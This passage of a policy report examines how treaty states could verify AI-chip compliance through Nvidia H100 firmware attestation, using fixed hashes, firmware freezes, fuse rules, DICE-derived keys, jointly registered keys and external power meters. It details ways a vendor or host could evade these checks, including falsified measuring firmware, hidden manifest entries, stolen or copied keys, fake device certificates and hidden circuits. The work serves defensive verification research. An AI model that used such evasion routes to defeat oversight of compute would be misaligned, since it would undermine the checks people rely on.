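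Nvidia releases firmware for the DGX H100 every three to four months, so a two-year freeze might replace about eight reviews with one. If IOActive is right that later reviews take 75–90% less effort than the first, the other seven would together take 0.7 to 1.75 times as much effort as the first, and the freeze would save roughly 40–65% of the work.

The timing may matter more than the labour. A government that decided in the second year to cheat could not hide it with a new release. It would have needed to get a hidden function past inspection before the freeze began, possibly before it knew what it would want to hide.

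Nobody seems to have published a proposal for exactly this. Aarne and Petrie come closest. Their devices would keep enforcing the agreed rules until all parties, or a large fraction of them, signed new ones, which they argue would make a sudden collapse of the agreement less likely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey, suggests a firmware update that permits only approved functions, with rollback protection to stop operators from returning to unrestricted firmware. The annex of hashes, the fixed term and the rules for fuses described below are this report's own combination of such parts.

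### What the annex would have to cover

| Item | Location | How the parties could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS, FSP firmware and external root of trust firmware | Flash memory on the board | Hash list, and write protection under a seal |
| The GSP's first loaded firmware and main firmware | Files that come with the driver | Hash list |
| Driver | The server's storage | Hash list, checked through the main processor's attestation |
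| Confidential mode, secure boot and debugging locks | Settings on the chip and server | List of allowed values |
| Minimum firmware versions | Fuses | Record of the starting values |
| The main processor's firmware | The server | Hash or version list |

Write protection, a circuit that blocks changes to the flash, does not protect the GSP's firmware, because the host supplies it at each start. On Nvidia's boards, the external root of trust already controls the flash, but the root of trust itself runs Nvidia's firmware, so a cautious inspector would also want a physical block on changes to the flash.

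The two states might not want to rely on Nvidia's reference values. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they could produce their own by jointly emulating a compliant chip's start-up, using technology that protects each side's secrets. They would also have to find out which of an H100's 64 records are the same on every chip and at every start, because a single hash in an annex works only for those records.

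Hash lists can detect a change only when somebody asks for a report. To cover the time between reports, Baker and colleagues propose sending queries at random times and requiring a fast reply, or using a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware. The counter would not detect firmware that Nvidia had signed but the annex did not list, unless the designers tied it to the annex. Baker and colleagues also suggest using electricity meters to confirm that a chip has operated continuously.

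Nvidia could disrupt a freeze without touching any chip, by suspending the manifest for the frozen version. Verifiers that used Nvidia's online services would then reject compliant chips. The treaty would have to let its annex override the manifest's status but still honor some revocations, such as one for a stolen device key.

Broken GPUs are a more ordinary problem. A replacement comes with the factory's current firmware and may have fuses that rule out the frozen version. If 5% of a site's 100,000 GPUs needed replacing each year, a two-year freeze would use up about 10,000 spares, which the operator would have to buy in advance. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes keeping spare nuclear instruments under joint seal. That is easy for a few instruments, but storing this many GPUs would take a warehouse.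 Every new GPU model would also need its own inspection and annex entries before an operator could use it in a covered data centre.

The parties would need to tolerate some mistakes. If operators accidentally installed the wrong driver on 0.1% of 100,000 GPUs, a strict rule would produce 100 breaches. The treaty could give a host a few days to report and correct an isolated error, and count only repeated or concealed errors as breaches.

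### Why the fuses must stay still

Rollback protection exists to push chips towards newer firmware, so it conflicts with a freeze. Let *F* be the security version number of the frozen firmware and *c* the minimum in a chip's fuses. The chip can run the frozen firmware only if *c* ≤ *F*, and it can still start an older, possibly flawed version if *c* < *F*. The parties need

*c* = *F*

for the whole term.

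Suppose *F* is 5 and Nvidia signs version 6. If a chip starts version 6 once and raises its minimum automatically, *c* becomes 6, and version 5 will never start on that chip again. An operator might cause this by mistake. A host might do it deliberately and then claim that its chips can no longer run the annex version. A vendor under orders could make a rival unable to comply in the same way if the rival's operators installed the update. A freeze that listed only firmware hashes would give the parties no way to restore these chips, so it also has to forbid raising the fuses and require the replacement of any chip whose fuses have been raised.

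A minimum that stays low is dangerous too, because it leaves flawed releases usable. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) therefore recommends having owners raise the minimum when they install a repair. This means any repair during a freeze has to raise *F* and *c* together.

Inspectors also need to know *c*. On some Ampere chips, the driver can read it from registers. Nvidia's public driver code does not show a comparable value for Hopper, but an inspector could test a sample of chips. If version 5 starts, *c* is at most 5. If a genuine version 4 for the same chip fails the version check, *c* is more than 4. It would be simpler if Nvidia included *c* in the signed report.

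Nvidia's Hopper boards show how a freeze could go wrong. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301*, an entry in a vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Hopper board firmware up to version 1.7.1 that could let an attacker make the system unavailable. Nvidia doesn't support downgrades from 1.8.0 to those versions. It doesn't cite the flaw as the reason, though that would be a sensible one. If a treaty had frozen version 1.7.1, compliant boards would have kept a publicly known flaw, and boards already on 1.8.0 would have had no supported way to comply.

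### How inspectors handle shared equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sometimes shares measuring equipment with the operator of a nuclear plant. This can save money and reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, set out the conditions:

- The equipment stays under seal, and the plant's staff cannot reach it unless the IAEA is present.
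- The IAEA approves and installs every upgrade and software patch.
- Analysts look for weaknesses in the equipment as the partners will actually use it, in addition to the normal tests for authorising an instrument.

Tolk and Zendel report that partners often find these limits frustrating and ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. They answer that a partner counts as a potential adversary unless the agency's director general orders otherwise. They assume this adversary has a state's resources, probably has a copy of the equipment to practise on, and may know of unpublished software flaws. They also admit that sealed equipment may cause operational trouble when it fails.

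The monitoring network for the nuclear test-ban treaty is a precedent for controlling changes rather than forbidding them. *Revalidation Process for International Monitoring System Waveform Technologies Stations* (Molero Alonso, Starovoyt and colleagues, 2023) describes the process for major upgrades and equipment changes that alter how a station responds to signals. Engineers at the organisation that runs the network submit a case to a Configuration Management Board, which decides whether the changed station needs revalidation. If it does, a separate Certification Group reviews the test report.

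Fixed equipment can serve for a long time under such a system. Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco report that most systems at the monitoring stations are more than 16 years old, and that operators have revalidated most stations once or never. They regard the equipment's age as a warning sign. A GPU would be obsolete for advanced AI long before it reached that age.

Approval can be slow when every state must agree. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly observation aircraft over each other's territory. Before a state could use new sensor technology, the treaty's commission had to certify it, and the technology had to be commercially available to all members, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. When Russia submitted data on a digital sensor for one of its aircraft, this started a review of at least 120 days, after which all members had to agree, as UNIAN's *US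 to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor* reported. In 2018 the United States delayed certifying an aircraft for six days. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* quotes an American official who told senators that the government "had to consult with some additional technical experts", but did not say what they had discussed.

Treaty software also needs someone who can still repair it. *The U.S./IAEA Workshop on Software Sustainability for Safeguards Instrumentation* (Pepper, Pickett and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2014 workshop in Vienna where participants complained that companies' ownership of code could keep the IAEA from seeing its source. The agency wanted to make minor changes itself, but it would then have been responsible for maintaining its own versions. Some instruments depended on a single programmer, who might leave or die. States that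 froze Nvidia's firmware should therefore obtain the source code, compilers and build instructions at the start. Otherwise only Nvidia could repair the frozen version, and after two years its engineers might have moved on to other chips.

### How often Nvidia's firmware needs repair

Nvidia issued at least two security bulletins in 2025 for firmware on boards that carry its data-centre GPUs. One covered the two Hopper flaws that Nvidia fixed in release 1.6.0. The UAE Cyber Security Council rated the more serious flaw, which was in a management controller, 8.1 out of 10. The other bulletin, Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025), came out in September and covered management controllers on DGX and HGX systems. It may also have covered the flaw that affected Hopper firmware up to 1.7.1. If that flaw had its own bulletin, Nvidia issued at least three.

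Nvidia issued at least three more security bulletins for its small DGX Spark computer between November 2025 and August 2026. The first announced fixes for 14 flaws, according to BeyondMachines, and the UAE Cyber Security Council said the worst could give privileged users access to protected areas of the chip. A thread on Nvidia's forum, *Security Bulletin: NVIDIA DGX Spark - May 2026*, discusses the second. The third, in August 2026, included a system firmware flaw that could let a privileged attacker run code and tamper with data, according to *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists DGX Spark versions before 1.110.13 as affected.

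A freeze would also cover the driver. Another forum thread, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, concerns a driver flaw from May 2026 with a severity score of 8.8. This brings the total to at least six relevant bulletins in the two years. However, only two clearly concern firmware on data-centre GPU boards, and a desktop computer's record is indirect evidence about an H100.

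Many of these flaws wouldn't let anyone falsify a report. For example, an attacker who can only crash a GPU mostly harms its owner. However, an ordinary company can treat flaws that require administrator rights as less urgent because it trusts its administrators, but under a treaty the administrators work for the state whose conduct is in question.

### Two lessons from AMD

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert examined the security processor in AMD's first generation of Epyc server chips. The processor supports SEV, a feature that encrypts a customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company cannot read it. The researchers extracted the secret keys that prove a chip is genuine and has this protection. With such a key, a dishonest cloud company could pretend that the protection was on and read the customer's data. A key from one chip was enough to attack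 customers on another chip that had no flaw.

AMD confirmed the flaws and issued fixes, and Buhren and colleagues sent AMD the extracted keys so that it could revoke their certificates. But the chips still accepted older signed firmware, so an operator could reinstall a flawed version and extract the keys. Buhren and colleagues concluded that software alone could not fix that generation, and proposed a new design for later ones. A freeze with *c* < *F* would have the same problem. If the frozen firmware itself exposed a chip's keys, repairing the firmware would not make those keys secret again.

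The second case also affected much newer chips. AMD's *AMD SEV Confidential Computing Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw, reported by Google researchers, in how the processor checks signatures on microcode, the updatable code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. An attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode and defeat the protection of a customer's virtual machine. The flaw affected every Epyc generation from the 7001 to the 9005 series. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36347* (2025) adds that the processor might also no longer execute instructions correctly. An H100's confidential mode depends on this kind of processor, so a treaty that froze the server's firmware in 2024 would have left the GPU's reports dependent on a vulnerable processor.

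AMD responded better this time. Customers who use the newest form of SEV can confirm from the attestation report that a machine has the fix. But according to Ubuntu, the Linux distribution, a full repair needs both new start-up firmware from the computer's maker and operating system updates that prevent failures when newer microcode runs with older firmware. A treaty that allowed microcode repairs but froze everything else might therefore prevent operators from installing a permitted repair.

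Firmware updates cannot fix some flaws. Baker and colleagues point to flaws in the boot ROM of Apple devices that nobody could fix electronically. If an accelerator had such a flaw, the parties could only stop relying on that chip or verify compliance by other means.

### Expiry dates

A short freeze limits how long known flaws stay open. If *r* relevant flaws become public each year and the parties repair them only at the end of a term of *T* years, the average number of known, unrepaired flaws at any moment is

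*rT* / 2

At a rate of two new flaws a year, firmware frozen for two years has an average of two open flaws, and firmware frozen for six months has 0.5. But the shorter freeze requires a new inspection every six months, which gives up much of the saving. The treaty must also specify what happens if the parties can't agree on the next version. Extending the old annex by 90 days would give them time to negotiate but leave its flaws open for longer.

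### Emergency repairs

An emergency repair clause would let the parties change the annex in the middle of a term. It could work like this:

1. Whoever finds a flaw reports it to a small technical board and demonstrates what an attacker could do with it.
2. The vendor supplies a repair that changes as little as possible, together with the changed source code.
3. Reviewers from each state have 14 days to compare the repair with the inspected version, build it themselves and check its hash.
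4. If enough reviewers approve, the board adds the new hashes. For the next 30 days, chips may run either version.
5. The board then removes the old hashes, and every chip must have a fuse minimum that matches the repaired version.

The AMD case suggests that the schedule is realistic. AMD released its first fixes to computer makers on 13 December 2024 and publicly disclosed the flaw 52 days later, on 3 February 2025. A 14-day review would have fitted in that gap, but a 120-day review like the one under Open Skies would not. However, the reviewers would have learned of the flaw while servers with AMD's processors were still exposed to it.

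A vendor under orders could abuse the clause by deliberately leaving a flaw in the frozen firmware, revealing it at a convenient moment and including altered code in the repair. The main defence is the requirement that changes be minimal, because reviewers can read a few hundred changed lines far more closely than a whole release. The board could also sort changes by their effect, as the test-ban organisation does. A repair to the code that measures firmware or signs reports would need a full inspection, while a repair to power management would need only a check that it changed nothing else.

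### Isolation

The parties could instead leave a flaw unrepaired and make it harder to reach. For example, the operator who raised the driver flaw on Nvidia's forum ran GPUs for a financial company on a network with no outside connection. It asked whether it had to install the fix, since an attacker would need local access.

That is a reasonable question for a bank, since isolation keeps most attackers out. Isolation does little for a foreign verifier, because the host already has local access. To help the verifier, it would have to keep the host's staff away from the hardware, as the IAEA's seals do. Inspectors would have to attend whenever a sealed server needed work, which is hard to imagine in a data centre that replaces GPUs every day. Harack and colleagues add that Nvidia did not design the confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, so a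 broken seal could matter a great deal.

### A smaller frozen core

If the parties freeze less code, they will probably freeze fewer flaws with it. Geelhood (2001) recommended that arms-control instruments use simple hardware, disable unused parts and run as little operating system as possible. According to Baker and colleagues, Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years, whereas some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines.

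On a GPU, the natural core to freeze would be the code that measures firmware and signs reports, and everything else could change under joint approval. It is unclear how small that core could be on an H100. If the GSP signs the reports, as Nvidia's engineer said, some of the code the parties most want to freeze may ship with each driver, alongside code that needs frequent fixes. Nvidia would probably have to separate the two before a partial freeze could work.

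The firmware of a separate device, such as the simple verification hardware that Harack and colleagues propose for data centres, would be easier to freeze. The device would run so little code that two states could inspect it thoroughly and might need to make few repairs over a term of several years, while the GPU next to it continued to receive Nvidia's security fixes. The states could also divide responsibility for the device. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a nuclear instrument in which the host supplies the hardware that handles its secrets and the inspecting party supplies the firmware.

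## Whether a signer can change what a chip measures without being noticed

Fixed hashes, logs, joint signatures and freezes mostly rely on the chip to report accurately which firmware it is running. But firmware does much of the measuring and reporting, and the vendor signs that firmware too. If altered firmware could report the old version's hashes, a verifier checking those hashes would accept it. Chip designers partly address this by making the key that signs reports depend on the firmware.

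### A reporting key that depends on the firmware

The method is called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), from an industry standards body, sets out the rules. Each chip has its own secret *S*, which only its first-stage logic can read. At every start-up that logic does the following:

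1. It hashes *M*, the first firmware that it is about to start.
2. It combines this hash with *S* to make a new secret, *K*.
3. It blocks access to *S* until the next reset and erases any copies from memory.
4. It hands *K* to the firmware and starts it.

The rule for the second step is

*K* = HMAC(*S*, H(*M*))

where HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key. Nobody can compute *K* without *S*, or work back from *K* to *S*. (The standard also allows a plain hash, H(*S* ‖ H(*M*)), but HMAC protects *S* better.) The chip can then derive the key that signs its reports from *K*.

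If the vendor replaces *M* with altered firmware *M′*, the altered firmware receives a different secret, *K′*. It cannot compute the old one because *S* is already locked, so it has to sign its reports with a different key.

An ordinary security fix also produces a new key, so a new key alone is not suspicious. The certificate for the new key identifies the firmware that the key belongs to. If the altered firmware writes the old hash into its report, the certificate will still contain the new hash. Nvidia's verification software checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report, so the altered firmware has to give its own hash or fail the check.

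This works only if the first-stage logic measures the firmware correctly, because a change to that logic does not change *K*. The Trusted Computing Group permits designs in which the manufacturer can update the logic, and advises that such updates leave *K* unchanged. Customers then have to trust whatever protects the update process. That may be acceptable for a company buying servers, but a vendor under orders could use such an update to alter how the firmware is measured without changing *K*.

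### What is known about the H100

The H100 derives its attestation key by a method of this kind. In Gu and colleagues' description, the derivation comes directly after the GSP's first loaded firmware passes its signature check, so that firmware probably contributes to the key. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published the formula.

*Hopper Confidential Computing*, a 2023 talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, gives more detail about the measurements. Its slides list these groups:

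| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed hardware configuration | Fuses for debugging, firmware revocation and confidential mode |
| Firmware in flash memory | Signatures of the firmware that the VBIOS loads, and tables of start-up data |
| Firmware from the driver package | Signatures of the code for the security processors |
| Start-up settings | Firewalls and the state of debugging interfaces |
| Settings made while running | Production or development mode, and separation between protected environments |
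| Software state | Values that drivers write into the chip's engines |
| Readable information | Driver and VBIOS versions, device configuration and an event log |

The fuses for firmware revocation are presumably the ones that retire old versions. If so, raising a chip's minimum version would change one of its measurements, which would help inspectors enforce a freeze, though the hash alone wouldn't show them the new minimum. The chip has too many registers to measure them all, so Nvidia selected the ones it considered most important for security.

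An Nvidia engineer explained in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* that the measurements sit in hardware registers that firmware can extend. But a program on the GSP signs the report, and altered signing code could ignore the registers and write down other values. Whether a verifier would notice depends on two things that Nvidia has left undocumented:

- *Which code affects the key.* If the key depends only on the first loaded firmware, but the signing code is in the main firmware, Nvidia could change the signing code and the key would stay the same. Even a verifier with fixed hashes might then accept a false report.
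- *Which code issues the certificate.* Only SEC2 can read the identity key that signs the certificate. If updatable firmware on SEC2 fills in the firmware identifier, an altered version could enter the old one.

An outsider could test for the first problem with the method Gu and colleagues used to capture certificates and reports from their own H100. The tester would install two signed releases in turn, ideally differing in a single component, and check whether the attestation key changed. If the key stayed the same when the main firmware changed, that would confirm the gap.

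### One update and two verifiers

Suppose both gaps are closed, so the key depends on all the code that can use it and the certificate always identifies that code correctly. The measuring firmware, which records the hashes of other firmware, currently has a hash that begins with 3f2a. Nvidia, under orders, signs an altered version whose hash begins with c81d. This version hides a change to the main firmware by reporting the main firmware's old hash. Nvidia also publishes a manifest that lists c81d, and the host installs the update.

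Two foreign verifiers then request reports. One follows Nvidia's manifests, and the other has its own fixed list of hashes.

| Check | Verifier that follows Nvidia's manifest | Verifier with fixed hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the certificate chain valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the certificate and report agree? | Yes, both give c81d | Yes, both give c81d |
| Is the measuring firmware as expected? | Yes, the new manifest lists c81d | No, the list says 3f2a |
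| Is the main firmware as expected? | Yes, the report gives the old hash | Yes, the report gives the old hash |
| Result | Accepts | Rejects |

A verifier can distinguish the false report from a true one only by checking the measuring firmware. A verifier that required a fixed hash for the main firmware but took the measuring firmware's hash from Nvidia would also accept the false report.

The second verifier can tell that the code it relied on has changed, but not whether the update is a falsification or a security fix. It can refuse further reports until its reviewers have examined the new version. The update's visibility is a serious obstacle for a state that wants to cheat secretly.

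The fixed hash can still fail if the original firmware leaks its secret. Suppose a flaw in version 3f2a lets the host copy *K* out of the chip. The host could then install the altered version, give it the stolen *K* and the old certificate, and have it report 3f2a. Both verifiers would accept. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a device that leaks this secret may be impersonated, and researchers have extracted keys from AMD's first Epyc chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel processors that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using only software. A vendor could also put such a flaw into the original version deliberately, so whoever inspects the firmware before a freeze should look especially hard for ways to extract keys.

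### Firmware and reference files

Under the same assumptions, any change to the GPU's main firmware changes the reported hash, as long as the firmware that does the measuring reports it correctly. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) points out that the H100's report covers the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself, which runs on the host computer. A malicious driver could tamper with the encrypted session between the driver and the GPU, so the verifier has to check the driver through the main processor's attestation.

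Nvidia can also change which measurements count as correct without changing the chip. Its *Architecture Overview* describes an online service that receives a chip's evidence, compares it with the manifest and returns a signed result. A verifier that accepts this result without examining the evidence could not detect a false one. Even if the verifier did the comparison itself, it would still depend partly on Nvidia. Intel's local verifier for Nvidia's GPUs, for example, takes its manifests and revocation data from Nvidia.

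According to the IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, anyone can list and download the manifests on Nvidia's public service. A foreign government could therefore save them all today and check daily for new or altered ones. It might still miss a manifest that Nvidia gave to only one verifier, unless verifiers also required each manifest to appear in a public log.

It should also look for manifest entries that become inactive. Nvidia's software checks that the driver manifest and the VBIOS manifest do not both contain an "active measurement" in the same position. This implies that an entry can be inactive, and a verifier probably doesn't compare a record that has no active entry. If so, Nvidia could hide a change by publishing a manifest with no active entry for the affected record. A verifier with its own list would still notice the change.

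### Settings that change without an update

Some of the H100's behaviour depends on settings outside the firmware. The Linux kernel documentation describes an interface on the FSP for reading and changing the device's configuration without new firmware. These settings, which it calls "knobs", include memory error correction, confidential mode, the links between GPUs, and the sharing of one GPU among several virtual machines. Each knob has a current value and a stored value that takes effect at the next start.

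Changing a setting produces no new release, so there would be nothing to log or sign. Whether the change shows depends on what the chip includes in its attestation report. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the report records which confidential mode the GPU is in, so a change of mode would show. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a list that matches every setting to a record in the report.

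A vendor could exploit this by adding a firmware option that makes reports less complete and leaving it off during inspection. The host would turn it on later without changing any firmware hash. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* says the inputs to DICE should represent all security-relevant properties of the program about to run, which would include a setting like this one. For the H100, reviewers would have to find every such option in the source code and confirm that the report reveals its value.

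### A repair that failed attestation

A documented case shows that changes outside the firmware can affect measurements and that the result can be hard to interpret. Nvidia explained in an advisory that its diagnostics could permanently switch off a faulty channel of HBM3 memory on certain Hopper GPUs by programming fuses. The GPU could then keep working normally, and the customer didn't have to return it.

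The repair changed the values that attestation checks. Five driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, did not recognise the change as legitimate, so some repaired GPUs failed with a message about mismatched measurements. Nvidia told customers that this was not a security vulnerability and recommended version 550.127.05 or later, which handles repaired GPUs correctly.

In this case, attestation correctly detected a physical change to the chip. But customers needed Nvidia to explain why a sound GPU had failed attestation, and most had no independent way to check the explanation. A dishonest host could also blame real tampering on a memory repair.

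The advisory also doesn't explain how the new driver solved the problem. Its manifest may list extra acceptable values for repaired chips, or its firmware may no longer measure the part that the repair changes. Either fix would be reasonable here, but could also be used to hide a harmful change. A treaty could limit the risk by naming the records that a repair may affect and listing their permitted values. Nvidia's software can already report which records don't match, along with the expected and actual values, so a verifier could accept mismatches in those records and reject any others.

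### Revocation answers

Nvidia's revocation service affects which chips and manifests pass, though it does not change the measurements. Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists three answers for a certificate: good, revoked and unknown. If an attacker had stolen a chip's key, Nvidia could answer "good" and keep the key in use. It could also answer "revoked" for a sound chip, which would make a compliant state look bad. When a certificate is revoked, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it.

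A verifier cannot tell from a single answer whether Nvidia is being honest. Each answer includes Nvidia's signature, the time it was produced and a period of validity. Verifiers in different countries could save their answers and compare them, and two conflicting answers for the same certificate and time would be hard for Nvidia to explain. Comparing answers would not detect a false answer that Nvidia gave to everyone.

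An isolated site can store manifests and revocation answers on its own premises using Trust Outpost, a product described in Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. The customer needs an agreement with Nvidia, which still supplies the data.

### Certificates for chips that do not exist

If Nvidia certified a key that is not in any GPU, an ordinary computer holding that key could answer each challenge with the hashes on the verifier's list. No firmware would need to change, so a freeze would appear intact.

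*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that attestation protocols do not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from adding a false device to a network in this way. The agency would not necessarily be able to read data on genuine devices already running. This is somewhat reassuring for cloud customers, but a state cheating on a treaty would need only the false reports.

A vendor might instead copy the secret of a real chip. Anyone who knows *S* can compute *K* for any firmware without running it, and the Trusted Computing Group accepts that the manufacturer may know *S*. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which covers confidential computing on main processors, treats it as normal for the vendor to know the attestation key or the secret behind it. CENSUS gives the example of Intel, which can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key and so could re-sign an altered report without breaking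 the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely. It is not publicly known whether Nvidia keeps copies of its H100s' identity keys.

A host could use false identities to hide real work. For example, it might use 10,000 GPUs for a forbidden training run while 10,000 false devices reported that they were idle. Inspectors could look for false devices by choosing identities at random and asking to see the chips. If 1% of the identities were false, a check of 300 would have a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one false identity. Random checks would not expose a copied identity, because the host could show inspectors the real chip.

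### Boot ROM and circuitry

No update can change a boot ROM, so a US government order in a crisis could not alter the ROMs of chips already in data centres. But Nvidia could have included a hidden, inactive function before manufacture, or could use a different ROM in future chips. Neither would show in a report, because the chip has no earlier stage to measure its ROM.

A hidden circuit might also replace one hash with another when it receives a particular signal, even if the firmware is exactly what the attestation report describes. The vendor might add such a circuit, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) also considers a manufacturer that changes the design during fabrication.

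### Routes and remedies

The table below compares these routes with four remedies, assuming that verifiers require the remedy being considered and that both gaps described for the H100 are closed. "Joint signing" includes countersigned manifests.

| Route | Fixed hashes | Public log | Joint signing | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main firmware | Works: a new hash fails | Partly: the release is public but may be harmful | Works if reviewers spot the change | Works: a new hash is a breach |
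| Measuring firmware | Works if earlier code measures it honestly | Partly: an honest hash leads to a public entry | Works if reviewers spot the change and earlier code is honest | Works if earlier code measures it honestly |
| Reference files | Works: the verifier uses its own list | Partly: a secret file becomes public | Works: a new file needs other signatures | Works: the annex replaces the file |
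| Settings | Partly: covers only settings that the report includes | Fails: there is no release to log | Fails: a setting needs no signature | Partly: the annex must list the setting and the report must show it |
| Revocation answers | Fails: hashes say nothing about certificates | Fails: a firmware log does not contain them | Fails unless states also sign revocations | Partly: the annex can override a suspended manifest |
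| False device certificates | Fails: the false device sends the right hash | Fails: it sends a logged hash | Fails: it sends an approved hash | Fails: it sends the frozen hash |
| Boot ROM | Fails: no earlier stage measures it | Fails: an entry cannot show what is in the chip | Fails: the chip runs it without checking a signature | Fails: a hidden function may already be there |
| Circuitry | Fails: hashes cover code, not circuits | Fails: there is no file to log | Fails: circuits need no signature | Fails: a hidden circuit may already be there |

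Fixed hashes and freezes work well against altered updates, the easiest route for a vendor at short notice. None of the remedies in the table deals with a dishonest certificate authority, or with a boot ROM or circuit that misreports measurements, because the remedies control only firmware and its reference values. Guarding against these requires checks on the chips themselves, on the keys, and on the data centre from outside.

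### Inspecting chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspection of an untrusted chip into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the manufactured chip matches its claimed design, and that the design has no backdoor. For both tasks, they could concentrate on the part of the chip that handles security.

To check whether chips match their design, inspectors could take some at random, remove their layers one at a time and compare images of the layers with the design files. If 1% of the chips were altered, destroying 300 would give inspectors a 95% chance of sampling at least one altered chip, though they would still have to recognise the alteration. Gu and colleagues note that the dense packaging of modern GPUs makes it risky to open one and probe its internal connections. That risk matters less to inspectors, who can ruin the chip, than to a thief, who would usually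 want it to keep working.

The second task is harder because an H100 has about 80 billion transistors and Nvidia would have to show a rival state some of its most valuable designs. A boot ROM is much smaller, and if Nvidia supplied the ROM's source code, reviewers could compile it and compare the result, bit by bit, with what they found in the chip. That would be a large improvement because the ROM performs the first check, on which all the others depend.

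No amount of imaging can show whether the manufacturer kept a copy of a chip's secret.

### Registering keys with witnesses

A certificate from someone other than the vendor could help guard against false devices. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, describes how a data-centre operator can certify the key of each device it receives, so that verifiers rely on the operator's root key. The operator has to trust the vendor's certificate when it registers a device, but later misuse of the vendor's root key does not harm devices already registered.

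Two treaty states could adapt this into a joint procedure:

1. Inspectors from both states watch as staff install and start a GPU.
2. Each state loads a random number into the chip's fuses from its own equipment, without showing it to the other.
3. The chip derives a new key from its original secret and both numbers.
4. The chip sends out the public half of the new key, together with a nonce from the inspectors.
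5. Both states sign a certificate for that key, and verifiers accept reports only from keys with both signatures.

With *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the random numbers, the rule could be

*K* = HMAC(*S*, *e*₁ ‖ *e*₂ ‖ H(*M*))

A vendor that had kept a copy of *S* could not compute *K* without both numbers. The method has a precedent in Caliptra, where one identity key depends on random data that the operator can burn into fuses on delivery. For a treaty, it matters that the foreign state supplies some of the data, because if an American operator chose all of it, the US government could compute *K* by obtaining the data from the operator and *S* from Nvidia.

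Because the rule includes H(*M*), changing the first firmware would change the key and make the joint certificate useless. The Open Compute Project calls this deactivation. The certificate works again if the old firmware is restored, so a state that wanted to ban a flawed version permanently would still have to revoke the certificate.

Registration would take a lot of work. If a site with 100,000 GPUs replaced 5% of them each year, inspectors would have to witness about 14 registrations a day. The H100 is not known to support this kind of fuse. Parts of the draft, including the part on confidential computing, are still blank. A malicious circuit could also leak the random numbers, so registration would work best alongside chip inspection.

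### Sensors outside the chip

Independent sensors can check a chip's reports without relying on its own measurements. An H100 in a server can draw up to 700 watts, and perhaps 100 when idle, so 10,000 idle GPUs should draw about 1 megawatt. If 10,000 GPUs reported that they were idle but a power meter showed 7 megawatts, the reading would contradict the reports, even if Nvidia had signed firmware that falsified them or issued false certificates.

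Electricity meters can show that chips are busy, but a permitted program and a forbidden one may use the same amount of power. The simple verification hardware that Harack and colleagues propose could reveal more if the states built it together, it had access to the data moving between chips, and the host could not bypass it, for example with an undeclared cable.

Harack and colleagues argue that all verification tools are imperfect and that states should combine them so that each covers weaknesses in the others. By the earlier arithmetic, if a cheating state has a 10% chance of falsifying its reports successfully, a clean report is about nine times as likely from a complying state as from a cheating one. With the addition of a sensor that independently catches 60% of violations and never raises a false alarm, a clean result from both the chips and the sensor would be about 23 times as likely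 from a complying state.
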